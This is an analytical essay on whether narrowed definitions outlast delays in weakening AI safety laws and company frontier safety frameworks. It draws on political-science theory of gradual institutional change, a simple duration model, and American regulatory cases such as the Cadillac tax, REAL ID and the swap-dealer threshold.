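# Do changed definitions weaken AI safety commitments more lastingly than delays?

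## How rules change slowly, and how AI safety frameworks are built

AI safety commitments are legal duties or public promises meant to limit the harm that advanced AI systems could do. Some are laws, such as the European Union's AI Act. Others are documents that AI companies write for themselves and publish, usually under a name like "frontier safety framework". In such a document a company lists the dangerous abilities it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. ("Frontier" here means the most capable models of the day.)

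Laws and AI safety frameworks can both lose force without anyone repealing them. A legislature or company can postpone a duty by changing only the date on which it starts. It can also change the definition of a term, threshold or category so that the duty covers fewer companies or models. Definition changes may seem likely to do more lasting damage, because a narrowed definition, unlike a delay, has no set end date. Testing this means asking how long each kind of weakening lasts before it expires or someone reverses it. How much protection it removes is a separate matter, since a two-year delay of a whole law may well do more harm than permanently narrowing one minor term. Some revisions also repair rules that did not work.

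Political scientists have spent some twenty years studying how rules that look stable come to have quite different effects from the ones they started with. Most of their cases come from pensions, health insurance and labour law, but their terms apply reasonably well to AI.

### Four kinds of slow change

*A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen, 2010) opens with the British House of Lords, a chamber of hereditary aristocrats. The Labour Party, founded in 1900, had every reason to abolish it but never did in a century of opportunities. A Liberal government cut the chamber's powers in 1911, a Conservative one added life peers in 1958, and a Labour one removed most of the hereditary members around 2000. The chamber ended up as a defender of civil liberties. Mahoney and Thelen start with this story because the theories of the time dealt mostly with how institutions begin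 and collapse, and had little to offer on how they change in between. Streeck and Thelen (2005), in the introduction to *Beyond Continuity*, had already complained that scholars tended to dismiss the changes they saw as minor adjustments. Mahoney and Thelen took four kinds of slow change from that earlier work.

Displacement, the most familiar type of change, happens when people remove the old rules and put new ones in their place. This can happen overnight in a revolution or take decades. In China and Cuba, market institutions grew up in competition with state-run ones and drew people away from them. The 2005 version of the idea put more weight on slow displacement. Its example, according to the blog summary *Characterising institutional change* (2011), was the liberalisation of certain markets in the 1980s, when long-subordinate liberal arrangements became dominant.

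With layering, reformers keep the old rules and add new ones on top of or beside them. For example, European social democrats stopped conservatives from dismantling public pensions but could not stop them from adding voluntary private ones. The conservatives hoped the balance would shift toward private pensions over time.

Drift occurs when a rule's text stays the same but its effect changes because circumstances have changed. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) gives the United States minimum wage as a simple example. Congress never indexed it to inflation, so it loses value every year that Congress does nothing, and anyone who wants a lower minimum wage only has to block increases. The paper uses "drift" only for cases where someone deliberately keeps the rule unchanged.

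Conversion also leaves the text unchanged, but someone actively turns the rule to a new purpose. The Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 targeted business trusts "in restraint of trade". Corporations then persuaded federal courts that union organising restrained trade, and used the act against the unions. Conversion can also strengthen protections. Congress made the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission weak more or less on purpose in 1964, but its officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, and judges read the law broadly. According to Mahoney and Thelen, the result was one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

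### Which kind to expect

Mahoney and Thelen predict which kind of change will occur from two factors. The first is whether the existing rule has defenders who can block changes to it, called veto players, such as a second legislative chamber or a constitutional court. The second is how much discretion people have in applying the rule. An official has plenty of discretion in deciding whether a worker is "actively seeking work" and so qualifies for a benefit, but almost none in applying a pension formula.

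When vetoes are strong and discretion is low, opponents can neither remove the rule nor bend it, so they add new rules beside it (layering). When vetoes are strong and discretion is high, the formal rule survives but nobody maintains it (drift). Weak vetoes favour open replacement when discretion is low and conversion when it is high. The typical agent of conversion is what Mahoney and Thelen call an opportunist, someone with no strong wish to keep or destroy the institution, who uses whatever discretion it allows.

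They adapted this grid, "with modifications", from a two-by-two table in the political scientist Jacob Hacker's *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004). The axes are nearly the same, but the two tables differ in every cell.

| Can defenders block formal change? | Discretion in applying the rule | Mahoney and Thelen expect | Hacker expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Low | Layering | Drift |
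| Yes | High | Drift | Conversion |
| No | Low | Displacement | Layering |
| No | High | Conversion | Open revision or repeal |

Part of the gap arises because Hacker's axes combine the strength of a policy's supporters with how much discretion it allows. The rest is a real disagreement. For Hacker, a blocked legislature makes conversion more attractive, because reformers who cannot pass a bill look for what they can do within the existing policy. Mahoney and Thelen reply, in effect, that a player strong enough to block a bill can usually block a reinterpretation as well. On drift, Hacker is thinking of tightly specified programmes that nobody can reinterpret or update. Mahoney and Thelen include lax enforcement, as when the American workplace safety agency enforces the same law vigorously under one president and weakly under the next.

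The minimum wage supports Hacker's view here, because it drifts even though a dollar figure gives officials no discretion. For AI rules, it seems safest to treat the grid as two good questions to ask of any rule and to put less trust in its answers.

### Placing postponement and redefinition on the map

A postponed rule looks a lot like deliberate drift, which Hacker's main example illustrates. In 1974 Congress passed a law on employee benefits, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act. A clause that hardly anyone noticed at the time exempted health plans that employers finance directly from state regulation. As the states later tried to extend health coverage, companies rushed to set up such plans. After that, they only had to prevent revision of the clause, which was fairly easy given their lobbying strength and the complexity of the subject. A postponed AI law has some of the same features.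 The duty remains in the law while the models keep improving, and whoever benefits from the delay only has to keep it in place.

Delays don't fit the definition of drift exactly, though. Drift happens through inaction, but moving a date requires an amendment, and Mahoney and Thelen count "amendments, revisions, or additions" as layering. Drift also weakens a rule that once had an effect, whereas a rule postponed before it comes into force hasn't had one yet.

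The power over timing described in Capoccia's *When do institutions "bite"?* may be a closer match. Public pressure can force a reform onto the agenda, but the pressure rarely lasts. If those in charge can choose when to act, they can wait for attention to fade and then shelve the reform or adopt a cosmetic one. Capoccia notes that this resembles drift.

Definition changes resemble conversion, since the familiar word stays and its effect changes. In strict conversion, the rule's text also stays the same, as when courts reinterpreted the words "restraint of trade" in the Sherman Act. If a parliament rewrites the definition of "high-risk system" in a public vote, Mahoney and Thelen would call that layering and Hacker would call it revision. Strict conversion in AI would be a company keeping a threshold such as "meaningful assistance" to a weapon-maker word for word, but quietly requiring more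 assistance before it counts as meaningful. Drift can also change what a definition covers, even if everyone reads it the same way. If a law covers only models above a fixed size, and developers learn to build dangerous models below it, the law covers a smaller share of dangerous models.

The kinds of change also combine in practice. *Combined modes of gradual change* (2017) traces the growth of German study programmes that combine university with work in a firm. Firms and universities negotiate the curricula without the chambers of commerce and trade unions that govern ordinary apprenticeships. The case involves layering, conversion and drift, and each can set off the next. The parallel worry with AI rules is that a delay allows time to rewrite the definitions, so that the rule that finally takes effect is different.

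### Do the labels explain anything?

Béland and Powell (2016), in *Continuity and change in social policy*, point out that conversion, layering and drift often describe an episode of change without explaining why it happened, or why it happened when it did. A more basic problem, they add, is that researchers on the welfare state have never agreed on what counts as a significant change or over what period to measure it, so one study finds resilience where another finds retrenchment. Mahoney and Thelen were aware of the first problem and used their grid to try to move from classification to causes. But every cell differs from those in the grid's previous version, so it is not yet much of a causal theory.

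Capoccia argues that if rules are always open to reinterpretation and coalitions are always shifting, it is hard to explain why many institutions remain stable. He also doubts that anyone can measure discretion, one of the grid's two axes, except where a rule sets an exact number.

Rocco and Thurston (2013), in *From metaphors to measures*, argue that the literature never produced clear empirical signs to tell drift, conversion and layering apart, which makes its findings hard to trust. They propose observable indicators for several of the mechanisms and check them against published studies in political economy. Capoccia prefers to measure how consistently connected laws use the same categories. He draws on an index by Lieberman and Singh, who scored nine policy areas, including the census, identity cards, marriage rules and schooling, yes or no for whether the state sorted people by ethnicity,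 then added up the scores. He argues that a category used in many areas is harder for courts and officials to reinterpret in any one of them.

The measurement problem is milder than it first looks when comparing delays with changed definitions. Anyone with the old and new versions can find an amended date or definition and note when, if ever, it was undone. Reinterpretation and drift don't change the text, so a count of definition changes based on comparing texts will miss the cases closest to true conversion, and may make redefinition look rarer than it is.

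### How a frontier safety framework works

The evaluation organisation METR proposed AI safety frameworks in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had written one, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared them clause by clause.

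Most AI safety frameworks are built around a conditional promise. If a model reaches a described level of dangerous ability, the company will have certain protections in place, and if it cannot provide them, it will hold the model back. Such a promise needs four parts.

Microsoft's framework sets capability thresholds from low to critical in each area of danger. In the area of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model rates "high" if, for example, it gives a person with ordinary scientific schooling meaningful help to develop and deliver a known weapon. Evaluations begin with a quick screening test, which is run during and after the first phase of training, again before release, and then at least every six months. A model that shows frontier-level ability gets a deeper assessment. Safeguards must then bring the risk down to medium or low. Executives receive the test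 results with a written case for release and decide whether to release the model. Meta's framework states a blunter consequence for its most serious threshold, which is that the company will stop development if it cannot reduce the risk.

METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve had some safeguards on release and a provision for changing the framework itself.

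The rules for changing a framework vary a good deal between developers. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting an outside trust. OpenAI sends changes through an internal advisory group. Magic, a small developer of coding models, requires its board's approval to raise a threshold, with input from external safety advisers. At Microsoft, one senior officer reviews updates, which the company makes public "where appropriate". In the passages METR quotes, Amazon, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA promise updates but don't name anyone who must agree to them.

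So every veto player in these arrangements sits inside the company or advises it, whereas legislation usually has to get past more people who can block it. The thresholds rely on words like "meaningful", "significant" and "severe", and Microsoft explains that it chose qualitative thresholds for their flexibility. Weak vetoes and high discretion put a voluntary framework in the bottom row of the table above, where the two theories make different predictions. Mahoney and Thelen would expect companies to reinterpret their thresholds quietly, while Hacker would expect them to rewrite the documents openly.

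Outside rules have begun to govern how developers amend their frameworks, though only to a limited extent. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, comply with it and review it every year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must include a changelog with each update and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. Their frameworks should also be at least state of the art. In the provisions METR quotes, neither text requires developers to get permission before a change, but both make amendments easier to see, which helps with the measurement problem.

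### Where the dates and definitions sit

Frameworks contain few calendar dates. Their timing rules mostly set intervals, such as the six months between Microsoft's tests, or require testing before release. To postpone a duty, a company would lengthen the interval or allow testing after release.

Definitions, by comparison, appear throughout a framework and determine which models it covers, what ability counts as dangerous, what protection counts as sufficient and when the company must stop. A single word can matter a lot. Meta, for example, sets its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, and on a plain reading a model stops being unique once a rival's product gives the same help. The threshold could then become harder to reach as the whole industry advances, even if nobody amends it. OpenAI measures one of its biological thresholds against the tools available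 in 2021, and that fixed date prevents this sort of drift.

Some clauses are hard to classify as either definition changes or delays. Magic promised to build a full system of dangerous-capability tests into its policy once a model scored above 50% on a public coding benchmark, and reserved the right to raise that threshold. Raising it would be a definition change, but its first effect would be to delay the testing. The same goes for any duty that begins when a company has "substantially modified" a model. Senate Bill 53 requires public disclosures when a developer does this, and leaves each developer to describe in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough. A company that changes those criteria also changes when a duty under state law applies to it.

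## Why a changed definition might outlast a delay

There are four reasons to expect a changed definition to outlast a delay. A delay expires by itself. A missed date is easier to notice than a narrowed term. Companies released from a duty will defend their exemption. Lawmakers copy definitions from one law into the next. Each could hold independently, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

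### Delays expire by default

Suppose a parliament postpones a duty by sixteen months. If it then does nothing, the duty begins when the sixteen months are up, and companies that want more time have to win another vote. If the parliament instead narrows the definition of "high-risk system", the narrow definition stays in force until supporters of the duty win a vote to widen it.

How much this matters depends on how hard votes are to win. In *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, Galvin and Hacker (2020) follow four American policies that drifted for decades and conclude that updating a law is generally far harder than blocking an update. One is the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which governs union organising at private companies. Congress last revised it in 1959. Reform bills had majority support in both houses in 1992 and 1994, but opponents blocked them with the filibuster, which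 lets a minority of senators prevent a vote. By 2018, 6.4% of private-sector workers belonged to unions, compared with about a third of all workers at the peak in the 1940s.

That case didn't involve a narrowed definition, but the politics look much the same once a parliament has narrowed one, because supporters of the new rule only have to block attempts to reverse it.

The argument is weaker for companies' own frameworks. If a chief executive and a board can amend a document within weeks, they can restore an old definition about as easily as they can extend a deadline. The argument also fails for a delay with no end date, such as one that lasts "until technical standards are ready". And a definition that lapses unless lawmakers renew it would work like a delay with an end date. How long a change lasts depends on what happens if nobody acts. Usually, a delay would end and a changed definition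 would stay in force.

### Missed dates are easier to see

If a company promises a safety report by June and has none in July, it has plainly broken its promise. If it instead narrows the definition of a "major" model, it can publish a report on every model that still qualifies and truthfully announce full compliance.

Galvin and Hacker think drift appeals to the people who benefit from it in large part because it is hard to see, and voters can rarely trace it to anyone. To interest voters, campaigners have to argue that things would have gone differently under an updated law, and such claims are complicated and easy to dispute. Anyone complaining about a narrowed definition has the same problem.

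Still, a legislature publishes a rewritten definition just as it publishes a new date. Only a quiet reinterpretation is hidden, and in AI outsiders may find it very hard to check for one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. So outsiders can read a company's threshold for automated research, but they have much less evidence for judging whether the company still applies it the same way.

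The visibility of a delay also doesn't reverse it by itself. People can see that a postponed law is not in force, but not which accidents it would have prevented. A set date probably helps mainly because journalists and campaigners know when to return to the issue, which makes it harder to wait for public attention to fade, the tactic Capoccia described.

### Exempt companies defend the exemption

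A company that a changed definition exempts from a duty stops hiring people to comply with it. After a few years, complying would mean starting over, so the company has good reason to fight to keep its exemption. A delay gives companies less reason to fight, because they know the duty is coming, and one that has already paid to comply may want its rivals to pay too.

A rule change can also damage the organisations that would campaign to reverse it. *Policy Feedback as Political Weapon* examines laws that conservative networks promoted across American states to weaken public-sector unions. Union membership and revenue fell sharply and stayed down, and public employees took less part in politics. The closest equivalents in AI might be the auditors and testing firms whose income depends on a duty their clients must meet. If a new definition exempts those clients, some of the firms will close,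 leaving fewer experts to argue for the old definition.

But groups that benefit from an arrangement don't always keep defending it. American health insurance is the best counterexample in Galvin and Hacker's study. Congress created public insurance for the old and the poor in 1965, and attempts at a large expansion then failed for 45 years. Insurers, drug companies and hospitals did well out of this until employers began dropping coverage. Between 2000 and 2007, the share of workers with insurance from their employer fell by almost ten percentage points. Insurers lost customers, hospitals had more unpaid bills, and the whole industry worried that a growing campaign for government insurance might succeed. Parts of the industry decided to negotiate, and the Affordable Care Act passed in 2010. Employers didn't change their position on labour law in the same way, because the decline of unions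 did them very little harm.

Beneficiaries defend an exemption as long as it serves their interests. An exempt AI developer might support ending the exemption if an accident at another exempt developer made a much harsher law likely.

Jacobs and Weaver's *When Policies Undo Themselves* (2014) sets out three ways a policy can weaken its own support: it can impose losses that organised groups did not expect, politicians can exploit voters' dislike of losing things, or the range of alternatives can grow. *When negative feedback becomes self-undermining* describes an example of the third, in which discontent with an instrument of environmental regulation built up over time and ended it when a workable replacement appeared. Jacobs and Weaver's earlier working paper, *Policy Feedback and Policy Change* (2010), argued that such negative effects are probably very common, and that scholars had paid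 too much attention to policies that strengthen themselves.

This is a reason not to assume that every exemption entrenches itself. But Jacobs and Weaver offer a framework with illustrations and don't estimate how often policies undermine themselves. The same three processes could just as well undermine a safety law as an exemption from it.

### Later laws copy the term

People who draft new laws often borrow definitions from earlier ones, whereas a start date applies only to the law that sets it. If Capoccia is right that a category used in many areas is harder to reinterpret in any one of them, a definition that spreads to other laws should be harder to change back.

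A narrow definition can survive for decades and limit the effect of a broader one, even if nobody copies it into later laws. Disability law in the United States is an example. Social Security Disability Insurance, created in 1956, pays people who can show that they are unable to work. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, which prohibits discrimination, rests on a broader idea of disability. Congress did not copy the old definition into the new act, but left it in place for benefits. Lawyers then argued that employers need not accommodate former employees who had been accepted for disability benefits, since such people must be unable to work. According to Galvin and Hacker, a Supreme Court decision in 1999 left trial judges to sort out the conflict case by case.

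Copying also protects broad definitions. If several laws already use the broad version of a term, a legislature that narrows it in one law creates a mismatch with the others. Copying therefore helps whichever version spread first, which won't always be the weaker one.

### A simple model

Some arithmetic helps separate how long a weakening lasts from how much protection it removes. The numbers here are invented, since nobody has measured them for AI rules.

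Suppose a delay lasts *d* years, and each time it runs out, lawmakers renew it for another *d* years with probability *p*. The first term is certain, the second happens with probability *p*, the third with probability *p*², and so on, so the average number of terms is 1 + *p* + *p*² + … = 1/(1 − *p*). The duty protects nobody during the delay, so the average loss is *d*/(1 − *p*) years of full coverage.

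If a definition change removes a share *s* of the coverage, and each year there is a probability *r* that someone reverses it, the change lasts 1/*r* years on average. The expected loss equals *s*/*r* years of full coverage.

A delay of 16 months (*d* = 1.33) with an even chance of renewal each time it expires loses the equivalent of about 2.7 years of full coverage on average. A definition change that removes a tenth of the coverage, with a 4% chance of reversal each year, loses 2.5. The definition change lasts more than nine times as long on average but removes slightly less coverage in total.

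| Change | Chance of renewal or reversal | Average duration | Cost in years of full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-month delay | 20% renewal each time | 1.7 years | 1.7 |
| 16-month delay | 50% renewal each time | 2.7 years | 2.7 |
| 16-month delay | 80% renewal each time | 6.7 years | 6.7 |
| Definition removing 10% of coverage | 10% reversal each year | 10 years | 1.0 |
| Definition removing 10% of coverage | 4% reversal each year | 25 years | 2.5 |
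| Definition removing 10% of coverage | 2% reversal each year | 50 years | 5.0 |

Small changes in the inputs can reverse the ranking by harm. With everything else at its starting value, the delay becomes less harmful than the definition change if the delay's chance of renewal falls below about 47%, or if the yearly chance of reversing the definition falls below about 3.8%. Nobody could estimate either number that precisely. The ranking by duration is much more robust, because lawmakers would have to renew the delay about 95% of the time for it to last 25 years on average. If the inputs are anywhere near right, it is fairly safe to claim that definition changes last longer, but not that they do more harm.

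Repeal changes the picture. Suppose that each time the delay runs out there is a 50% chance of renewal, a 5% chance that lawmakers repeal the duty altogether, and a 45% chance that it takes effect. One delay in ten then ends in repeal. If lawmakers restore a repealed duty with the same 4% yearly chance, each repeal costs 25 years of full coverage on average. A tenth of that is 2.5 years, which brings the average cost of the delay from 2.7 years to about 5.2. A small risk of repeal has nearly doubled it, and a definition change would have to remove about 21% of the coverage to do as much harm. (If nobody could ever restore a repealed duty, the average would be infinite, and the comparison would need a cut-off date.)

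The model's biggest simplification is that *p* and *r* stay constant. In practice, *r* falls over time if exempt companies increasingly resist losing their exemption, and rises if the exemption undermines itself in one of the three ways Jacobs and Weaver describe.

### Delays that never end

An expiry date can prompt the people who benefit from a temporary policy to lobby for its extension. *Political Veto Points and the Politics of Drift* quotes an analysis of American tax cuts that Congress wrote with end dates. Republicans expected the end dates to help them, because wealthy taxpayers already receiving the money would press hard for an extension and have a reason to fund Republican campaigns. On this view, companies that benefit from a delay would lobby to extend it before it expires, and they are better organised than their opponents.

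One extension may also make the next more likely. Companies that have seen a date move once may stop preparing, and then say truthfully that they are not ready. If the chance of renewal is 50% the first time and 80% every time after that, the 16-month delay lasts about 4.7 years on average, compared with 2.7 years if the chance stays at 50%.

This is a weakness in the argument that changed definitions last longer than delays, but those who benefit from a delay still have to win every vote to extend it.

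### Definitions that the next government restores

A definition lasts only until someone with the power to change it wants to. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration made deep cuts to the disability rolls. Congress responded in 1984 with a law that made it harder to end people's benefits and ordered new standards for assessing disability. Officials then relied less on strict medical tests and more on whether a person could realistically hold a job. By the mid-2000s more than half of recipients had mental or musculoskeletal conditions. The cuts provoked a reversal within a few years, but the broader definition of disability that replaced them lasted for decades.

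However, the people who lost benefits knew they had lost them. A narrower definition of AI creates no such group, because people rarely know that a test nobody ran would have protected them.

Elections can also make reform possible. Democrats passed the Affordable Care Act when they controlled both Congress and the presidency, and the welfare reform of 1996 followed a Republican victory in both houses. That suggests *r* is close to zero for long periods and then briefly quite high. Galvin and Hacker chose two main cases that ended in major reform and two that did not, so their cases don't show how often reform happens. Even successful reform tends to be partial. The Affordable Care Act built on employer insurance and left most of it in place, and a government that restores an AI definition might likewise keep some of the exemptions that companies rely on.

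### Short delays in a fast-moving field

In the model, a year of coverage is worth the same whenever it falls. That may be badly wrong for AI. METR measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. A 16-month delay therefore spans about 4.4 doublings. If the trend continues, AI models at the end of the delay will handle tasks about 22 times as long as AI models could at the start.

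The doubling time itself looks robust. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change in either direction would still mean tasks 16 to 31 times as long.

It is less clear what a 22-fold increase means. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, shows that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Progress also varies by type of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful. Naam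 (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's figure was growing more slowly than the extrapolations. The 22-fold figure probably overstates what changes during a delay to a law about AI in hiring, but it may be more accurate for a law about cyberattacks, since a computer can check whether an attack worked.

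A steady doubling time doesn't make the early years special, because every 16-month period contains the same 4.4 doublings. The objection must also assume that something hard to undo will happen during the delay, such as a developer releasing a dangerous model whose weights anyone can download. With that assumption, the objection is strong. If only the first five years count, the modeled delay removes about 2.5 years of full coverage, while the definition change removes about 0.5, even if it lasts 25 years.

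Fast progress may also reduce how long definitions last. Few technical terms in AI law are likely to go 25 years without revision, and each revision is a chance to restore what an earlier one removed, or to remove more.

### What each side predicts

| What to look at | If definition changes last longer | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| A delay runs out | The duty usually takes effect | Lawmakers extend the delay again or repeal the duty |
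| A new government or a scandal | The narrow definition survives | Lawmakers restore the old one |
| Laws compared with company frameworks | Definitions outlast delays by more in laws, where new decisions are harder | The gap is small in both, or there is none |
| Exempt companies | They stop preparing and lobby to stay exempt | They split, and some ask for the duty back |
| Later laws | Drafters copy the narrow term | Drafters write their own or return to the broad one |

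The objection about fast progress is that delays do more harm, even if definition changes last longer, because dangerous abilities arrive before the duty takes effect.

Recent AI cases can test some of these predictions much better than others. A 16-month delay ends soon enough to see what happens next, but a definition that a company or parliament narrowed in 2023 has had only about three years in which someone could reverse it. After three years, 88% of such definitions would remain if the yearly chance of reversal were 4%, and about half would remain if it were 20%. A handful of surviving definitions is too few to distinguish well between those rates, even though the rates imply average lifetimes of 25 and 5 years.

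## Delayed and redefined rules outside AI

Regulations outside AI have a much longer record. The five American rules below deal with health insurance, identity cards, financial contracts, banks and wetlands. Congress or a federal agency postponed three of them and redefined the other two.

These five cases illustrate what can happen to delayed and redefined rules, but they cannot show how often each outcome occurs. Delays that end on schedule rarely make the news, so any list of well-known delays will overrepresent those that dragged on. The five cases were also chosen for their different outcomes, so the fact that one of the three delays ended in repeal is not evidence that a third of all delays do.

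### The Cadillac tax

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 included a 40% tax, known as the Cadillac tax, on the most expensive health plans that American employers provide, starting in 2018. It applied only to the part of a plan's value above a threshold, which in 2022 would have been about $11,200 for one person and $30,150 for a family, according to the Tax Foundation, a think tank. The tax was meant to slow the growth of health costs, reduce the tax advantage of job-based insurance, and help pay for the rest of the Act.

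Congress delayed the Cadillac tax twice, according to Snell & Wilmer's *Congress Kicks the Can Down the Road Again*. A law of 18 December 2015 moved the start date to 2020, and a law of 22 January 2018 moved it to 2022. Congress then repealed the tax before anyone had paid it, in Public Law 116-94 of 20 December 2019, which Thomson Reuters' *2020 Appropriations Legislation Repeals Cadillac Tax and Makes Other Changes* summarises.

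All three changes were clauses in large spending laws, so Congress never had to defend any of them in a separate bill. The law firm Bricker Graydon's *The Cadillac Tax* describes the 2018 delay as giving Congress more time to decide on repeal. The 2015 law, which first delayed the tax, also made it deductible, according to Newfront's *Cadillac Tax Fully Repealed*. The deduction would have lowered the cost for whoever paid the tax, so even the first delay changed the rule's content.

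Opposition to the tax was unusually broad. Cigna's *Excise "Cadillac" Tax* lists employers, unions and insurers among those who wanted it repealed or modified, and a group called the Alliance to Fight the 40 campaigned for repeal. Both parties disliked it too. Nearly everyone stood to gain a little from slower growth in health costs, but people who each gain only a little seldom organise.

The timing is the most useful detail for judging other delays, because it shows that a deadline can be at risk two years before it arrives. Congress acted about two years before the tax was due each time: in December 2015 for a 2018 start, January 2018 for a 2020 start and December 2019 for a 2022 start. In the previous section's simple model, lawmakers decide whether to renew a delay when it runs out. Here they decided well before then, probably because employers design health plans far in advance and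 wanted an answer early.

It is unclear whether the delays caused the repeal, since Congress might have repealed such an unpopular tax anyway. But if the tax had started in 2018, it would have been raising money by 2019, and Congress would have had to give up actual rather than projected revenue to repeal it.

### REAL ID

The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 proposed more secure identity cards, and Congress passed the REAL ID Act in 2005. The act set minimum standards for driving licences and identity cards. Federal agencies, including the one that runs airport security, would eventually refuse cards that did not meet the standards, although travellers could still use a passport.

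The first REAL ID deadline was 11 May 2008. According to Fox News' *Real ID deadline nears, lawmakers warn of privacy concerns*, states objected to the cost, the loss of their own authority and the risk to privacy. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gave them until May 2011 and then longer. A December 2013 timetable required every card to comply by October 2020, according to Racket News' *Timeline*. In spring 2020 the department postponed that deadline to October 2021 because of the pandemic, and in May 2021 it postponed it again to 3 May 2023. A March 2023 rule, reproduced in part in LexisNexis' *REAL ID Enforcement Date Extended* (2023), moved the deadline to 7 May 2025. Enforcement began that day, almost 17 years after the first deadline.

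DHS thought the extensions had made the problem worse. Its *Minimum Standards for Driver's Licenses and Identification Cards Acceptable by Federal Agencies* (2025) warned that people who had seen the deadline move so often might expect it to move again and feel no urgency about getting a card. As of January 2024, only about 56% of the cards in circulation met the standard, and in 22 states the share was below 40%. The warning is good evidence that each extension makes the next one more likely, since it comes from the department that granted them.

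Still, the law had some effect while DHS was postponing it. The DHS (2023) notice describes two deadlines, one for states to bring their licensing systems up to standard and a later one for individuals to hold a compliant card. By 2016, 23 states complied fully, 27 states and territories had extensions, and six neither complied fully nor had an extension. More than half the cards in the country met the standard before any traveller needed a compliant one. In the simple model, a postponed duty protects nobody, which is too pessimistic when people start preparing for the duty early.

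The REAL ID deadline finally held, but in January 2025 the TSA (2025), which runs airport security, announced a rule that let agencies phase in enforcement if they judged that security, practicality or the effect on the public called for it. The announcement was headed "Rule does not extend REAL ID deadline". Agencies had to publish their plans and coordinate them with DHS, as AILA's *DHS Final Rule on Phased Approach for Card-Based Enforcement Provisions* (2025) explains, and reach full enforcement by May 2027. An agency could therefore start on time and take up to two more years to enforce the requirement in full.

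Three factors probably help explain why this delay ended in enforcement while the Cadillac tax was repealed. The states had spent years and a good deal of money on compliance, which would have been wasted if the law were abandoned. DHS could enforce the act without a new vote in Congress. And because the law dealt with terrorism, few politicians would have wanted to repeal it.

### The swap-dealer threshold

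A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something like an interest rate, a currency or the price of gas. After the financial crisis of 2008, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required firms that deal in swaps to register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Registered dealers must follow rules on managing risk, holding collateral and keeping records. Congress told the regulators to exempt firms that deal in only a small, or "de minimis", amount, and let the regulators set the threshold.

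In May 2012 the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set the threshold for being a "swap dealer" at $3 billion of dealing over twelve months, but the threshold would start at $8 billion and fall to $3 billion only at the end of 2017. The agencies therefore postponed a stricter definition, so this case combined delay and redefinition from the start.

The regulators had a decent reason for caution, because they had little data on the market when they chose the $3 billion figure. They set it at 0.001% of the market's estimated size, a ratio that several commenters had suggested. They expected better data once firms began reporting their trades, and told CFTC staff to study the threshold before it fell. The CFTC's *De Minimis Exception to the Swap Dealer Definition* (2018) records that the commission postponed the fall twice, in October 2016 to the end of 2018 to allow time for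 more information, and in October 2017 to the end of 2019 so that staff could do more analysis. In November 2018 the commission made the $8 billion threshold permanent.

By then the commission had trading data for the whole of 2017, and used it to estimate how much a $3 billion threshold would add:

| Share involving at least one likely registered dealer | At $8 billion | At $3 billion | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
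| Value of swaps | 99.95% | 99.96% | $19 billion |
| Number of trades | 99.77% | 99.83% | 2,404 |
| Firms on the other side of a trade | 88.80% | 90.75% | 680 |

On these figures, the lower threshold would have brought in very little. The commission also argued that it might lead small dealers to stop dealing to avoid the cost of registering. Local businesses that use swaps to protect themselves against price changes would then have fewer firms to trade with.

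The campaign group Better Markets said that protecting 680 more firms was significant regardless of the percentage. It also objected that staff had counted a firm as a likely dealer only if it traded with at least ten others. Six senators pointed out that the commission had no usable figures for the value of swaps on oil, gas, crops and other physical commodities. Registered dealers took part in only about 86% of trades in those markets, compared with more than 99% elsewhere. The commission replied that lower coverage was acceptable there because many of the dealers were energy or farming businesses for which swaps were a sideline.

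The commodity gap weakens the commission's case. But for financial swaps, the evidence that the $3 billion threshold was too low looks fairly strong, and the 2018 decision may well have corrected a number that regulators had more or less guessed.

The delay helped produce that decision. Because the $3 billion threshold had never taken effect, the commission could permanently weaken the original rule in November 2018 without changing any firm's obligations that day. After six years at $8 billion, it could measure how the market worked at that threshold but only estimate how it would work at $3 billion. Firms had also arranged their business around the higher figure. In *Statement of Chairman J. Christopher Giancarlo Regarding the Final Rule*, CFTC chairman Giancarlo (2018) said the rule would give the market certainty that the threshold would not fall.

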